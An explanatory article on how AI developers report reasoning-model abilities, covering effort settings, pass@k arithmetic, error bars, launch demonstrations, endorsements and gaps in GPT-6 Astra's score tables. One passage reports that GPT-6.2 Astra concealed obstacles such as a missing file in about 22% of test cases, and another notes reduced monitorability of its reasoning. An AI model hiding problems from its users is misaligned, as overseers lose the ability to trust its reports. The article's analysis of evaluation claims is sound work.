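# How AI companies report the progress of reasoning models, and how outsiders check it

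## What a reasoning model is and how its abilities are announced

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an early version of the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and other leading AI companies followed with their own. When a company releases a new reasoning model, the public learns about its abilities mainly from the company, often before many outsiders can use it. The evidence available at release or afterwards consists of demonstrations and endorsements, release documents and their scores, repeats of the tests by outsiders, audits of the tests, competition answers and solved research problems, companies' measurements of their own work, and reports by safety testers.

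### Why a reasoning model has no single score

OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever leads to rewarded answers. The training works on the chain of thought, the intermediate text that the model writes before its answer. According to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's post announcing o1, the model learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and drop an approach that was not working. The company also plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. Accuracy rose with the amount of computing used in training and with the amount used for each answer. Both plots use a logarithmic scale for computing, so each equal step along the axis multiplies the amount by the same factor.

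That dependence on computing at answering time makes scores awkward to report. Developers usually offer a setting, the reasoning effort, that controls how much a model reasons before it answers, and this setting can greatly change the score. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*. They used SRE-Bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does when only its machine code is available. SRE-Bench has 262 program files with six tasks each, and a model solves a file only if it completes all six. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, solved 5.8% of the files per attempt at medium effort and 55.8% at maximum effort, where it wrote about eight times as much text.

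Differences in effort can also make models hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, solved 72.2% per attempt at medium effort. That was well above Sol's best score, and Astra used about a seventh of the text that Sol needed at maximum effort. Astra wins either way, but when two models are closer, readers need to know the effort behind each score to tell which is better.

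In the score tables of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for that model, one test is labelled "w/ tools" and another "no tools", because a model that can search the web or run code is in effect taking a different test. Tools are one part of the harness, the software around a model during a test, which also sets its memory, prompts and limits. When Spence and colleagues used a standard harness, capped steps and time, and kept cybersecurity safeguards switched on, Sol fully solved only 31.5% of the SRE-Bench files that produced a gradable result. OpenAI's table gives Sol 55.9% on this benchmark and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 12.5%. The Claude figure is the same as the one Spence and colleagues obtained under the capped conditions, so OpenAI's table appears to compare models tested under different conditions. Sol led Claude Opus 5 by 19 points under the capped conditions, compared with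 43 in OpenAI's table.

### One attempt, several attempts and a vote

Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. In a majority vote, also written cons@k for "consensus", the model answers the same question k times and the tester submits the most common answer. Pass@k requires someone who can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. A majority vote needs no answer key, but it fails whenever the model's most common answer is wrong, and it suits questions with short answers better than tasks that involve writing a program or a report.

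A model's reported score can depend heavily on how many answers it gives per problem and how the final one is chosen. On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI reported 74% for o1 with a single answer per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a separately trained scoring function picked from 1,000 answers. A version of o1 with extra programming training scored 213 points on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with 50 submissions per problem, and 362, above the gold-medal threshold, with 10,000. The gain can also be small. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, a vote among 64 answers raised o1's score from 77.3% to only 78.0%.

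How much should several attempts help? Suppose that every task had the same chance p of success and that attempts were independent. The model would then fail a given task k times running with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

OpenAI reported that Sol solved 55.9% of SRE-Bench in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If each attempt at any file had an independent 55.9% chance of success, Sol would be expected to solve 1 − 0.441^4, or about 96%, within four attempts. That would leave about 10 of the 262 files unsolved, compared with the 82 that Sol left.

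The mistake is assuming that all tasks are equally difficult. If a model always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the other half, its pass@1 and pass@4 are both 50%. If it instead had an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, pass@1 would still be 50%, but pass@4 would be 94%. Any variation in difficulty makes pass@k lower than the formula gives, and Sol's failures do cluster on hard tasks. In the breakdown by Spence and colleagues, Sol solved every network-protocol and file-format program within four attempts. It solved one of the 16 game files written in the programming language Rust.

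The pattern holds at every effort setting that Spence and colleagues tested. The fourth column below shows the formula applied to their pass@1 figures. Their score for Sol at maximum effort is 0.1 points lower than OpenAI's.

| Model and effort | Tokens per attempt (thousands) | Pass@1 | Pass@4 if all tasks were alike | Actual pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 28.9 | 5.8% | 21% | 8.8% |
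| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 70.9 | 16.7% | 52% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 143.3 | 41.2% | 88% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 241.5 | 55.8% | 96% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 20.7 | 52.3% | 95% | 67.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 34.2 | 72.2% | 99% | 90.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 69.7 | 88.0% | nearly 100% | 99.2% |

(Tokens are the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes.)

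For someone who runs Astra once, the relevant figure is 88.0%, not 99.2%. Astra produced both correct and incorrect submissions on 69 of the 262 files, and the benchmark's private grader told them apart. A security analyst with an unknown piece of malware has no such grader, and Spence and colleagues did not test whether Astra could pick out its own correct submission.

### How far chance can move a score

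A benchmark is also a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats its questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the makers could have asked. The score on the draw is then an estimate of the score on the pool, and the standard error measures how far such an estimate typically strays. For n independent questions marked right or wrong, and a score of p, it is

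standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. For a model that scores 85%, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/198), or about 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from about 80% to 90%. Companies have nonetheless quoted scores on this test to a tenth of a point. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, tested one model on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and sampling settings. The model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant with so few questions.

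The best models now score well above 85%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), an outside tester's results page, has a top score of about 95%, and the firm no longer runs the test on new models because scores are too high to tell them apart. OpenAI still included it in the Astra launch post, with 96.0% for Astra, 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 92.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the lowest of the six scores. Astra's lead over Gemini is between one and two questions. Even the 3.4-point gap between Astra and Fable 5 is within the margin of error, which is about 4.6 points for the difference between two separately measured scores if each model answered every question once.

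Both models in that last comparison faced the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard. For such cases, Miller recommends taking the difference between the models' scores on each question, which cancels part of the noise. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would shrink to about 3.3 points, and the gap between Astra and Fable 5 would just exceed it. Doing this calculation properly requires the results on individual questions, which launch tables don't include. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons, re-analysed one public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

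The simple formula can also understate a benchmark's standard error, because it assumes that the questions are independent. Many tests include several questions about one text, or the same question in many languages. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. SRE-Bench has the same problem because its 262 files are different builds of 19 programs. The formula gives Sol's score a standard error of about 3 points. The true figure is very likely larger, but it would have to be much larger to cast doubt on Astra's 32-point lead over Sol.

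### What appears at a launch, and who reads it

The release of GPT-6 Astra was typical. It began with a press briefing, where OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might come to mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities). He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A video showed the model formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while it handled errands such as booking a tennis court. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers got it over the following days, so most people who read the claims on the day of the announcement could not try the model.

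A company makes its case for a new model in a launch post on its website. OpenAI's post for Astra includes demonstrations, praise from customers and nine tables of scores comparing Astra with Sol and four models from Anthropic and Google. Many of the cells for the Anthropic and Google models contain only a dash. The test conditions are in the small print, which includes 17 footnotes. On one puzzle benchmark, for instance, OpenAI ran Astra in its own harness with two settings changed. A line under the tables reads "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", and OpenAI adds that it tested its models in its research environment or through its programming interface, where output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. A subscriber who doesn't change the effort setting may therefore get noticeably weaker results than the tables suggest.

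Companies publish a longer document, the system card, about a model's tests, risks and safeguards. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated Sol and two smaller models in the same family as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and so in need of extra safeguards. The card for Astra details a decline in monitorability, which is how well a human or another program can follow what the model is doing from its written reasoning. The launch post also mentions this decline, but much further down than the headline scores.

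Researchers once established which model was best mainly in peer-reviewed papers. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), a survey of 139 releases from 2025, concludes that press releases and company blogs have largely taken over this role. Unlike a peer-reviewed paper, a launch post has no reviewer who can delay publication until a missing detail is supplied.

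Baack and colleagues name two audiences for these announcements: prospective users and the developers who build products on the models. Chan's July 2024 essay *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* adds journalists and rival laboratories, and observes that people use the numbers to decide which company is ahead and which model to use. Chan is sceptical of the practice but considers a large gap decent evidence that one model is better, while a gap under one percentage point means little. Chan also notes that companies may exaggerate without meaning to, since knowing how good a model is "is genuinely difficult".

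Some organisations test the models themselves. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and publishes the average score with its uncertainty. ARC Prize, which maintains a family of abstract puzzle tests, tested o1 with the same harness it had used for earlier models, so that the scores were comparable. Such checks matter because models have sometimes done worse in independent tests than in their developers' own, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Outside testers are not always fully independent, however. METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release, and OpenAI gave it access that ordinary customers do not have, including the raw chain of thought. METR (2026) disclosed that, in return, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal team had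 to approve the report before publication.

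## Live demonstrations, anecdotes and endorsements

Most people first learn about a new model from selected examples, such as a clip of a finished game, a customer's praise or a user's story of a project gone wrong. A genuine example shows that something happened at least once, but not how often it happens, which is usually what someone deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know.

### What one success is worth

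If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, it has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries (1 − 0.95^20). The calculation is the same as for pass@k, where k is the number of tries. In a demonstration, though, the company's staff can pick out one success to show, and viewers may never learn how many tries were made.

| Success rate per try | Chance of a success to show after 1 try | After 20 tries | After 100 tries |
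|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 80% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

How much a viewer should learn from a good clip depends on how many attempts the company made. Suppose the viewer starts out thinking that the model is equally likely to have a 5% or an 80% success rate. If the company announces a single attempt in advance and it works, the viewer should become 94% confident in the higher rate, because a success is 16 times as likely at 80% as at 5%. If the company makes 20 attempts and shows the best, a good clip was likely at either rate, so the viewer's confidence should rise only from 50% to 61%.

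The company also chooses the tasks. If it tries a model on many projects and shows only the ones that went well, viewers whose work resembles the other projects won't learn that the model did worse on them.

A genuine clip shows that a task is not entirely beyond the model, since retrying wouldn't help if it were. Sometimes that is enough to matter, even if the model usually fails. OpenAI reported that Astra discovered and used two previously unknown software vulnerabilities during one cybersecurity test. An attacker can often tell whether a break-in worked and try again if it didn't, so a low success rate would not reassure defenders much.

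### From the o3 livestream to Astra's edited clips

OpenAI announced o3 in a livestream in December 2024, almost four months before its customers could use the model. Much of the excitement was about o3's score on ARC-AGI, the first of ARC Prize's puzzle tests. Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, argued that the video misled many viewers about how o3 had earned that score. OpenAI had trained o3 on public examples of the puzzles, hundreds of them in Marcus's estimate, but an average listener might have thought that it had seen only a few sample items before the test, as a person would. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added to the confusion by saying that the company hadn't "targeted" the test. OpenAI's chart also left out a result from an MIT laboratory that was about halfway between those of o1 and o3, so the jump looked larger than it was.

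Marcus is a persistent critic of AI companies, but he accepted that training on the public examples was within the test's rules. He objected to the impression the livestream left. François Chollet, who created the test, publicly agreed that it would have been best to show a result for o3 without that training.

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in another livestream, using charts with bars that didn't match their numbers. Five minutes in, it showed a bar chart with bars of the same height for 69.1% and 30.8%. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out that the bar for 52.8% was taller than both. The 52.8% was a GPT-5 score and the 69.1% was its predecessor's, so the error made the new model's lower score look higher. Half an hour into the stream, a chart about deception by the models had a shorter bar for 50.0 than for 47.4.

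Altman jokingly called the badly drawn bar charts "a mega chart screwup from us". OpenAI corrected them in its blog post, but the recording still had the originals, according to Futurism's *Off the Charts*. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, and the numbers printed beside the bars make that unlikely. Still, livestream viewers see a chart for only a few seconds and will probably notice the heights of the bars first.

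To present GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI relied heavily on recorded examples of the model operating ordinary software. Axios reported that these included laying out a circuit board in the design program KiCad, building a 3D city in the game engine Unity, animating a car transmission and filling out a draft tax return. OpenAI wrote that Astra could do many time-consuming tasks "faster than you can". In a footnote to that claim, it explained that the times are the reported elapsed times of the demonstration runs and that "the displayed clips are edited excerpts". Editing is a reasonable way to make long runs watchable, but it can also remove wrong turns. OpenAI did not state in the footnote how many runs it made before it had one to show.

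The same launch post also reports scores that can be compared with the clips. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer-use tasks that gives partial credit, Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task. On AutomationBench, another test of professional work, it scored 41.4%, more than double Sol's 18.1%. On OpenAI's internal design tasks, it scored 50.0% to Sol's 47.4%, a much smaller improvement than viewers might expect from the clips of games and renderings.

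Users added many more clips of the same kind. jmduke (2026), in *It's just a model*, described a "whiplash" between the excitement of the launch and the experience of using Astra, and blamed it partly on the attention given to things that looked impressive. Social platforms reward video and animation. Most viewers don't know the software behind a 3D scene, so they can't tell how much of the work the model did and how much existing tools did. Some users made their clips much more informative by describing the conditions. Matthew Berman, who reviews AI products, posted a clone of the game SimCity and added that Astra had worked on it for five days and still wasn't finished, according to Code Newsletter.

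### Who endorses a model

The Astra launch post also quotes people outside OpenAI, and all the quotations are favourable. Several of these people work at companies that tried the model early: Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin; Higgsfield AI, which makes tools for creative work; Harvey, which makes legal software; and the trading firm Jane Street.

These customers know their fields and had their own tasks to try. Cognition and Jane Street both said that Astra achieved the best results yet on their internal benchmarks. Neither quotation includes a score or names the rival models, and outsiders can't repeat the private tests. Higgsfield's chief executive said that Astra used "up to 20% fewer tokens" than other models the company had tested, so the reduction on most tasks could be much smaller. Cognition was adding Astra to its own product, Devin, on launch day, so its praise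 for the model also advertised Devin.

The selection arithmetic also applies to endorsements. If 20 companies try a model and each has only a 30% chance of liking it, the chance that at least four like it is still about 89%, and four quotations are enough for a launch post. OpenAI picks the early testers and which of their remarks to print. A reader can't tell whether the satisfied customers were four out of five or four out of fifty.

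Higgsfield and Harvey also supplied favourable results for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. This time Higgsfield gave a success rate, reporting that 73% of its internal 3D generations succeeded on the first try. The test was still private and run by a business partner, but readers can at least see that about a quarter of first attempts failed.

Early testers who published their own reviews were freer to complain, and their opinions varied. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, got early access, used more than 20 billion tokens and was very impressed. A general verdict after such heavy use is worth more than a clip, because the tester will have seen the model fail as well as succeed. Lenny's Newsletter's *GPT-6 Astra is a banger*, also based on early access, describes programming projects that Astra completed after earlier models had repeatedly failed. The media company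 Every was more reserved in *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*. Its reviewers liked Astra's writing and designs, but found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was still better at complicated apps and that Astra added unnecessary text and interface elements. The programmer Simon Willison, whose blog many developers read for its tests of new models, wrote on launch day that he had little to say about Astra because he had not tried it yet.

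Two of the people quoted in the post work for organisations that test models. One of them, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, contributed one line, "end of one era, start of another". The line conveys enthusiasm, but it appears in the section on scientific discovery with no test or figure that readers could check. Epoch AI was less enthusiastic about the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. It reported that the model solved a record number of problems in one set of open mathematical questions but showed no clear improvement over the previous model in automating real research.

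The most useful endorsement came from Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, because his organisation ran the test and published the details. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Kamradt said that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and set the baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed each level. "Human parity" here therefore means parity with ordinary people who finished the level. Astra achieved the 96% figure in the more favourable of two test set-ups.

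ARC Prize's endorsement also deserves extra weight because ARC Prize had expected the opposite result. Before launching the test, it expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even when they solved the games, and it acknowledged that Astra had proved this wrong.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

At the Astra press briefing, Greg Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, a bigger claim than any in the endorsements, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI itself did not officially call the model AGI.

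ARC Prize went further than OpenAI's official position by explicitly declining to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra's efficiency in unfamiliar games is evidence on that question, and ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization". But it added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are deterministic, have a narrow format and fixed goals, and lack the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. OpenAI's launch post quotes Kamradt on human parity but omits this caveat.

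The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* treated the ARC-AGI-3 result as third-party verification of a genuine jump. That seems right, but the outside evidence doesn't support Brockman's larger conclusion. The article also pointed out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so a declaration of AGI was worth money. Jensen Huang, who also said that AGI had arrived with Astra, has an interest too, because he heads Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. These interests don't make either man wrong, but they matter more here than they would for a score that others can check, because AGI has no agreed test and listeners have little besides the speaker's judgement to go on.

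### The complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented it as a model for "your hardest projects". This time the best-known anecdotes were hostile. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark collected many of them in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). Eight minutes after the launch, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called the model basically unusable. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who regularly tries new models, found it erratic, strange and harder to steer. He called it OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 without clear progress.

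The software developer Theo Browne gave the most detail, in a long essay on why he hated the model. He had asked it to improve a Rust-language rewrite of the TypeScript compiler, a widely used programming tool. It ran for seven days without improving anything. It kept trying to make the program smaller, which made the program 56% slower. Browne then told it not to work on size, and it ran for four more days without submitting any changes. On another project, it stopped after two hours to ask him about an internal temporary file whose name he could not have understood. When he asked why his working copies of some code had become slow, it wrote four paragraphs about how package managers store files, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 told him in one sentence that his disk was too slow.

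These stories need the same test as the demonstrations. A model that succeeds 95% of the time has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 tasks, and when a great many people use even an excellent model, some are certain to see spectacular failures. The worst failures then spread, as with Browne's essay, which more than a million people read. GeekPark also had many reactions to choose from, and it reported in its headline that the model had flopped in real use.

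Several things make the complaints more credible than isolated anecdotes. Mollick had also tried earlier releases, and bad luck is a weaker explanation when a regular reviewer's verdict changes. Browne also praised the model's code reviews and said it had designed a network set-up that saved him $25,000 a month. In OpenAI's own tests, when GPT-6.2 Astra met an obstacle such as a missing file, it concealed the problem in about 22% of cases, up from 11% for its predecessor.

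Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported OpenAI's response to critics. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch and that some reviewers had tested a version without them. The timing of the reviews is consistent with his account. Shumer could hardly have reached his verdict in eight minutes, so he had probably used the model before its release. Browne's two compiler runs took 11 days in total, and GeekPark described them within hours of the launch, so most of that work must have involved a pre-release version.

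The defence doesn't explain the later feedback, though. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that it was still mostly negative ten days after the launch, when customers had been using the released version. The round-up isn't a random sample of users either, but it covers many more people than the three famous critics. Altman also conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

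Mollick's remark about progress is harder to accept as a general claim. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on a robotics benchmark where the previous record was 20%, and considers the model highly intelligent but poor at working out what its user wants. GeekPark similarly found that it did very well on sharply defined problems in 3D design and physics but badly on long projects that required communication. If these assessments are right, the flattering clips and the angry essays may both be accurate, since a demonstration is usually a sharply defined problem and rewriting a compiler is a long project.

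### What demonstrations are good for

A demonstration can reveal an ability before anyone has thought to write a benchmark for it. The developer Thomas Ricouard used GPT-6.2 Astra to combine street maps with French survey data into a 3D model of Paris that runs in a browser and contains more than 131,000 buildings. GPT-6.2 Astra kept adjusting the scene in response to screenshots. The project shows that the AI can carry out work of this kind and size, which a programming test score would not have revealed. Observers can't derive a success rate from it, however. Mollick, despite his criticism, also used GPT-6.2 Astra to build an interactive space elevator.

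Once a company releases a model, users can also repeat a demonstration or set their own task. Willison asked GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to write a program that turns a city map of Yonkers into a giant robot, a task he had also set for rival models. Neither managed the transformation properly, and the results looked worse than those of Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Using the same task for every model prevents the tester from choosing a task that suits a favourite, although the result of a single attempt still depends a lot on luck.

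A few attempts are enough to expose a large exaggeration. If a model succeeded at a task half the time, it would fail five independent attempts in a row only about 3% of the time. This check works best for short tasks with a published prompt. Few people could repeat Berman's five-day run even once.

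## What release documents include, leave out and change

Score tables are more useful to readers than clips and quotations, because every model in a row is supposed to have been tested on the same tasks. But the company chooses which benchmarks and rival models to include, and it can edit the page after publication. Three studies from 2026 examined these choices across many models. OpenAI's post for GPT-6 Astra is an example from a single release.

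### Which benchmarks developers highlight

Baack and colleagues listed every benchmark mentioned in the main announcements for the 139 releases they studied, which came from 11 developers including OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) were each mentioned by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release.

These percentages can overstate how hard it is to compare models, because an obscure benchmark counts as much as a popular one. Suppose each of the 11 developers reported the same ten benchmarks plus five that nobody else used. Of the 65 benchmarks, 55 (85%) would belong to a single developer, yet readers could compare any two models on ten tests. The actual overlap is smaller than in this example. The most popular benchmark, the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics exam, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. The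 tenth most popular appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If developers chose benchmarks independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 only about 22% of the time.

Some of the fragmentation has innocent causes. The sample includes models that generate images, audio or video, which need different tests from models that write text. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them. Developers also have good reason to drop a test once the best models all score near the maximum, as they now do on GPQA Diamond.

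Baack and colleagues also checked whether developers describe the same benchmark in the same way. They sorted what each benchmark's makers claim it measures into eight broad groups with 22 narrower categories, such as coding, mathematics and strategic planning, and compared these categories with the labels in the announcements. One researcher assigned the categories and the team discussed doubtful cases, which is a weaker check than having two people classify everything separately. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of releases presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, xAI moved it from coding to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba at one point labelled it "text".

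Baack and colleagues conclude from these patterns that benchmarks in announcements serve less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices", which developers use to tell a story of progress and strengthen their market position. The labels support the claim of flexibility, but they are weaker evidence that developers are deliberately telling a story. "Cost-efficient Intelligence" may just be a natural heading in an announcement about a cheap model, and "text" is not very promotional.

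The argument is least convincing for GPQA Diamond, because most readers of a launch post will surely see it as just a science test. The benchmark's makers wanted hard questions for research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Baack and colleagues suggest that a high score may therefore indicate a potentially dangerous, superhuman system.

Developers increasingly write the tests themselves, which is a better reason for suspicion. They had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used to report their own models' results, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. More than half of the 36 dated from 2025. A developer that writes a test chooses the tasks and can see how its model does before deciding whether to mention the test.

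Developers could easily select results this way. If two equally good models took 60 tests, each would score higher on about 30 by chance, and either company could fill a table with wins. Showing that developers do this would require knowing which tests they ran but left out, or whether they tend to drop a benchmark after a rival overtakes them. Baack and colleagues recorded only what the announcements highlighted. Their data are good evidence that readers often can't compare models from launch posts, but provide little evidence about how far developers intend that.

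### Who reports a score, and in how much detail

Launch posts are only part of the public record. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, from both developers and outsiders. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score.

For the 98.2% of scores that come from only one party, that party is usually an outsider, such as a leaderboard that covers hundreds of models, rather than the developer. Outsiders supplied 186 of the 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance. Scores reported only by the developer were most common for agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, but made up only 15.1% even there. Still, when a model has only one reported score on a benchmark, readers have nothing to compare it with, whoever produced it.

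They also can't easily repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues defined a minimal set of settings that someone would need for a repeat. For an ordinary benchmark there are just two:

- the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words;
- the maximum number of tokens the model may write.

Results on agentic benchmarks must also include the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. At least one required setting was missing from 96.5% of results, and the two agentic settings were never reported.

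Developers reported the two basic settings less often than outsiders, who also left out most of them. In 180 cases where both had reported a score for the same model and benchmark, developers' entries contained 0.0% of these settings on average, compared with 16.6% for outsiders' entries.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the zero. The 180 cases are less than half a percent of the combinations in the database, and Reuel and colleagues took their records from a community repository, where a setting can be missing because nobody copied it over. They also report that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation it should have, but this low figure may mostly reflect gaps in a separate collection of benchmark descriptions. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks in the database have a matching entry in that collection. Among the benchmarks used on GPT-5, those with an entry were 93%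 complete, and the rest were 11% complete.

The minimal set is also lenient in that it doesn't require developers to report the reasoning effort, the setting that raised Sol's SRE-Bench score almost tenfold in tests by Spence and colleagues. A developer could fill in both basic fields and still leave out the condition that matters most for a reasoning model.

*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined where developers get the scores they report for rival models, which Reuel and colleagues did not. It covered 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For eight of the reports, the developers had rerun all the rival models under one set-up. For 22, they had copied some or all of the comparison scores from elsewhere. Eight reports included a test by a third party.

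The count of eight is strict, since it excludes 20 reports coded as taking a mixed approach to rerunning rival models. Another two were coded as rerunning none, and ten didn't say. Practice may be improving, since four of the eight date from 2025, a year that contributed only ten reports to the sample, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

Türkoğlu used two language models to code the reports and a third to settle disagreements. A script checked that every quotation the models relied on appeared in the report, but no person checked whether the models had interpreted it correctly. The first two models' codes matched fairly well on these three questions. The sample covers 2020 to 2026, with only 12 reports from the last two years, and leaves out models whose documentation doesn't link to a paper. Those models are probably the worst documented, so reporting across all models may be worse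 than the sample suggests.

Rerunning rival models under one set-up removes differences in prompts and limits, but the developer knows how to get the best out of its own model and has little incentive to take the same care with a competitor's. Copied scores come from the rival's maker, which had every reason to find good settings, but those settings may differ from the ones used for the new model. Türkoğlu recommends that developers rerun rivals and mark any score they copied. Marking a score takes almost no effort, and readers who see the mark know which weakness to look for.

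### The blank cells in the Astra tables

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra contains 40 rows of scores, with columns for four rival models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the 160 cells for rivals, 89 are empty. Gemini has a score in only eight rows. Thirteen rows have no rival score, so readers can at best compare Astra with OpenAI's Sol.

OpenAI explains some of the gaps. According to a footnote, Fable 5 and 5.1 refuse most of the questions in three life-science and chemistry tests. The footnote doesn't explain why Opus 5 and Gemini also have no scores in those rows. Another row measures Astra together with Auto-review, an OpenAI safety feature, so there was no equivalent rival to test. OpenAI gives no reason for many other gaps, including those in two tests of handling very long documents. One reason may be the cost of running competitors'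 models.

Some scores in the table don't come entirely from the model named at the top of the column. The Fable scores on two benchmarks come from Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI substituted answers from Opus 5 when Anthropic's safeguards blocked Fable 5.1. Both choices are defensible, but OpenAI discloses them only in footnotes.

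Eight rows are labeled "internal", meaning that OpenAI built the test and outsiders can't repeat it. Four of these rows include at least one rival. The text of the post also describes a ninth test, of attacks on recently discovered software vulnerabilities, as internal, but its row lacks the label.

The missing scores matter most where the post makes a claim about the whole field. OpenAI introduces Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", where aligned means roughly that it behaves as its makers and users intend. Only one of the six rows in the alignment table includes a rival model. That row measures safety when operating a computer, and Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of cases, compared with 9.5% for the best Anthropic model. The lead is large, but it comes from one internal test of one kind of work. Another row, for a test called Impossible ExploitGym, lists only Astra's score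 of 100%, without even a score for Sol.

The table is still a change from the year before. Baack and colleagues found no benchmark for bias, harm or safety in any of the 2025 announcements they studied. OpenAI now reports such tests in the launch post, where many more people will see them, although readers can learn little from most of the scores except that Astra improved on Sol.

### The rows OpenAI printed and the test it left out

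OpenAI published losses as well as wins. Of the 27 rows with at least one rival, Astra leads in 21, ties in one and trails in five.

| Benchmark | Astra | Sol | Best rival in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | no score | 65.0% (Fable 5.1) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 (Fable 5.1) |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | 65.1 | 68.1 (Opus 5) |
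| FrontierCode, extended set | 64.5% | 60.6% | 64.9% (Fable 5) |
| FrontierCode, main set | 53.3% | 47.5% | 53.5% (Fable 5) |

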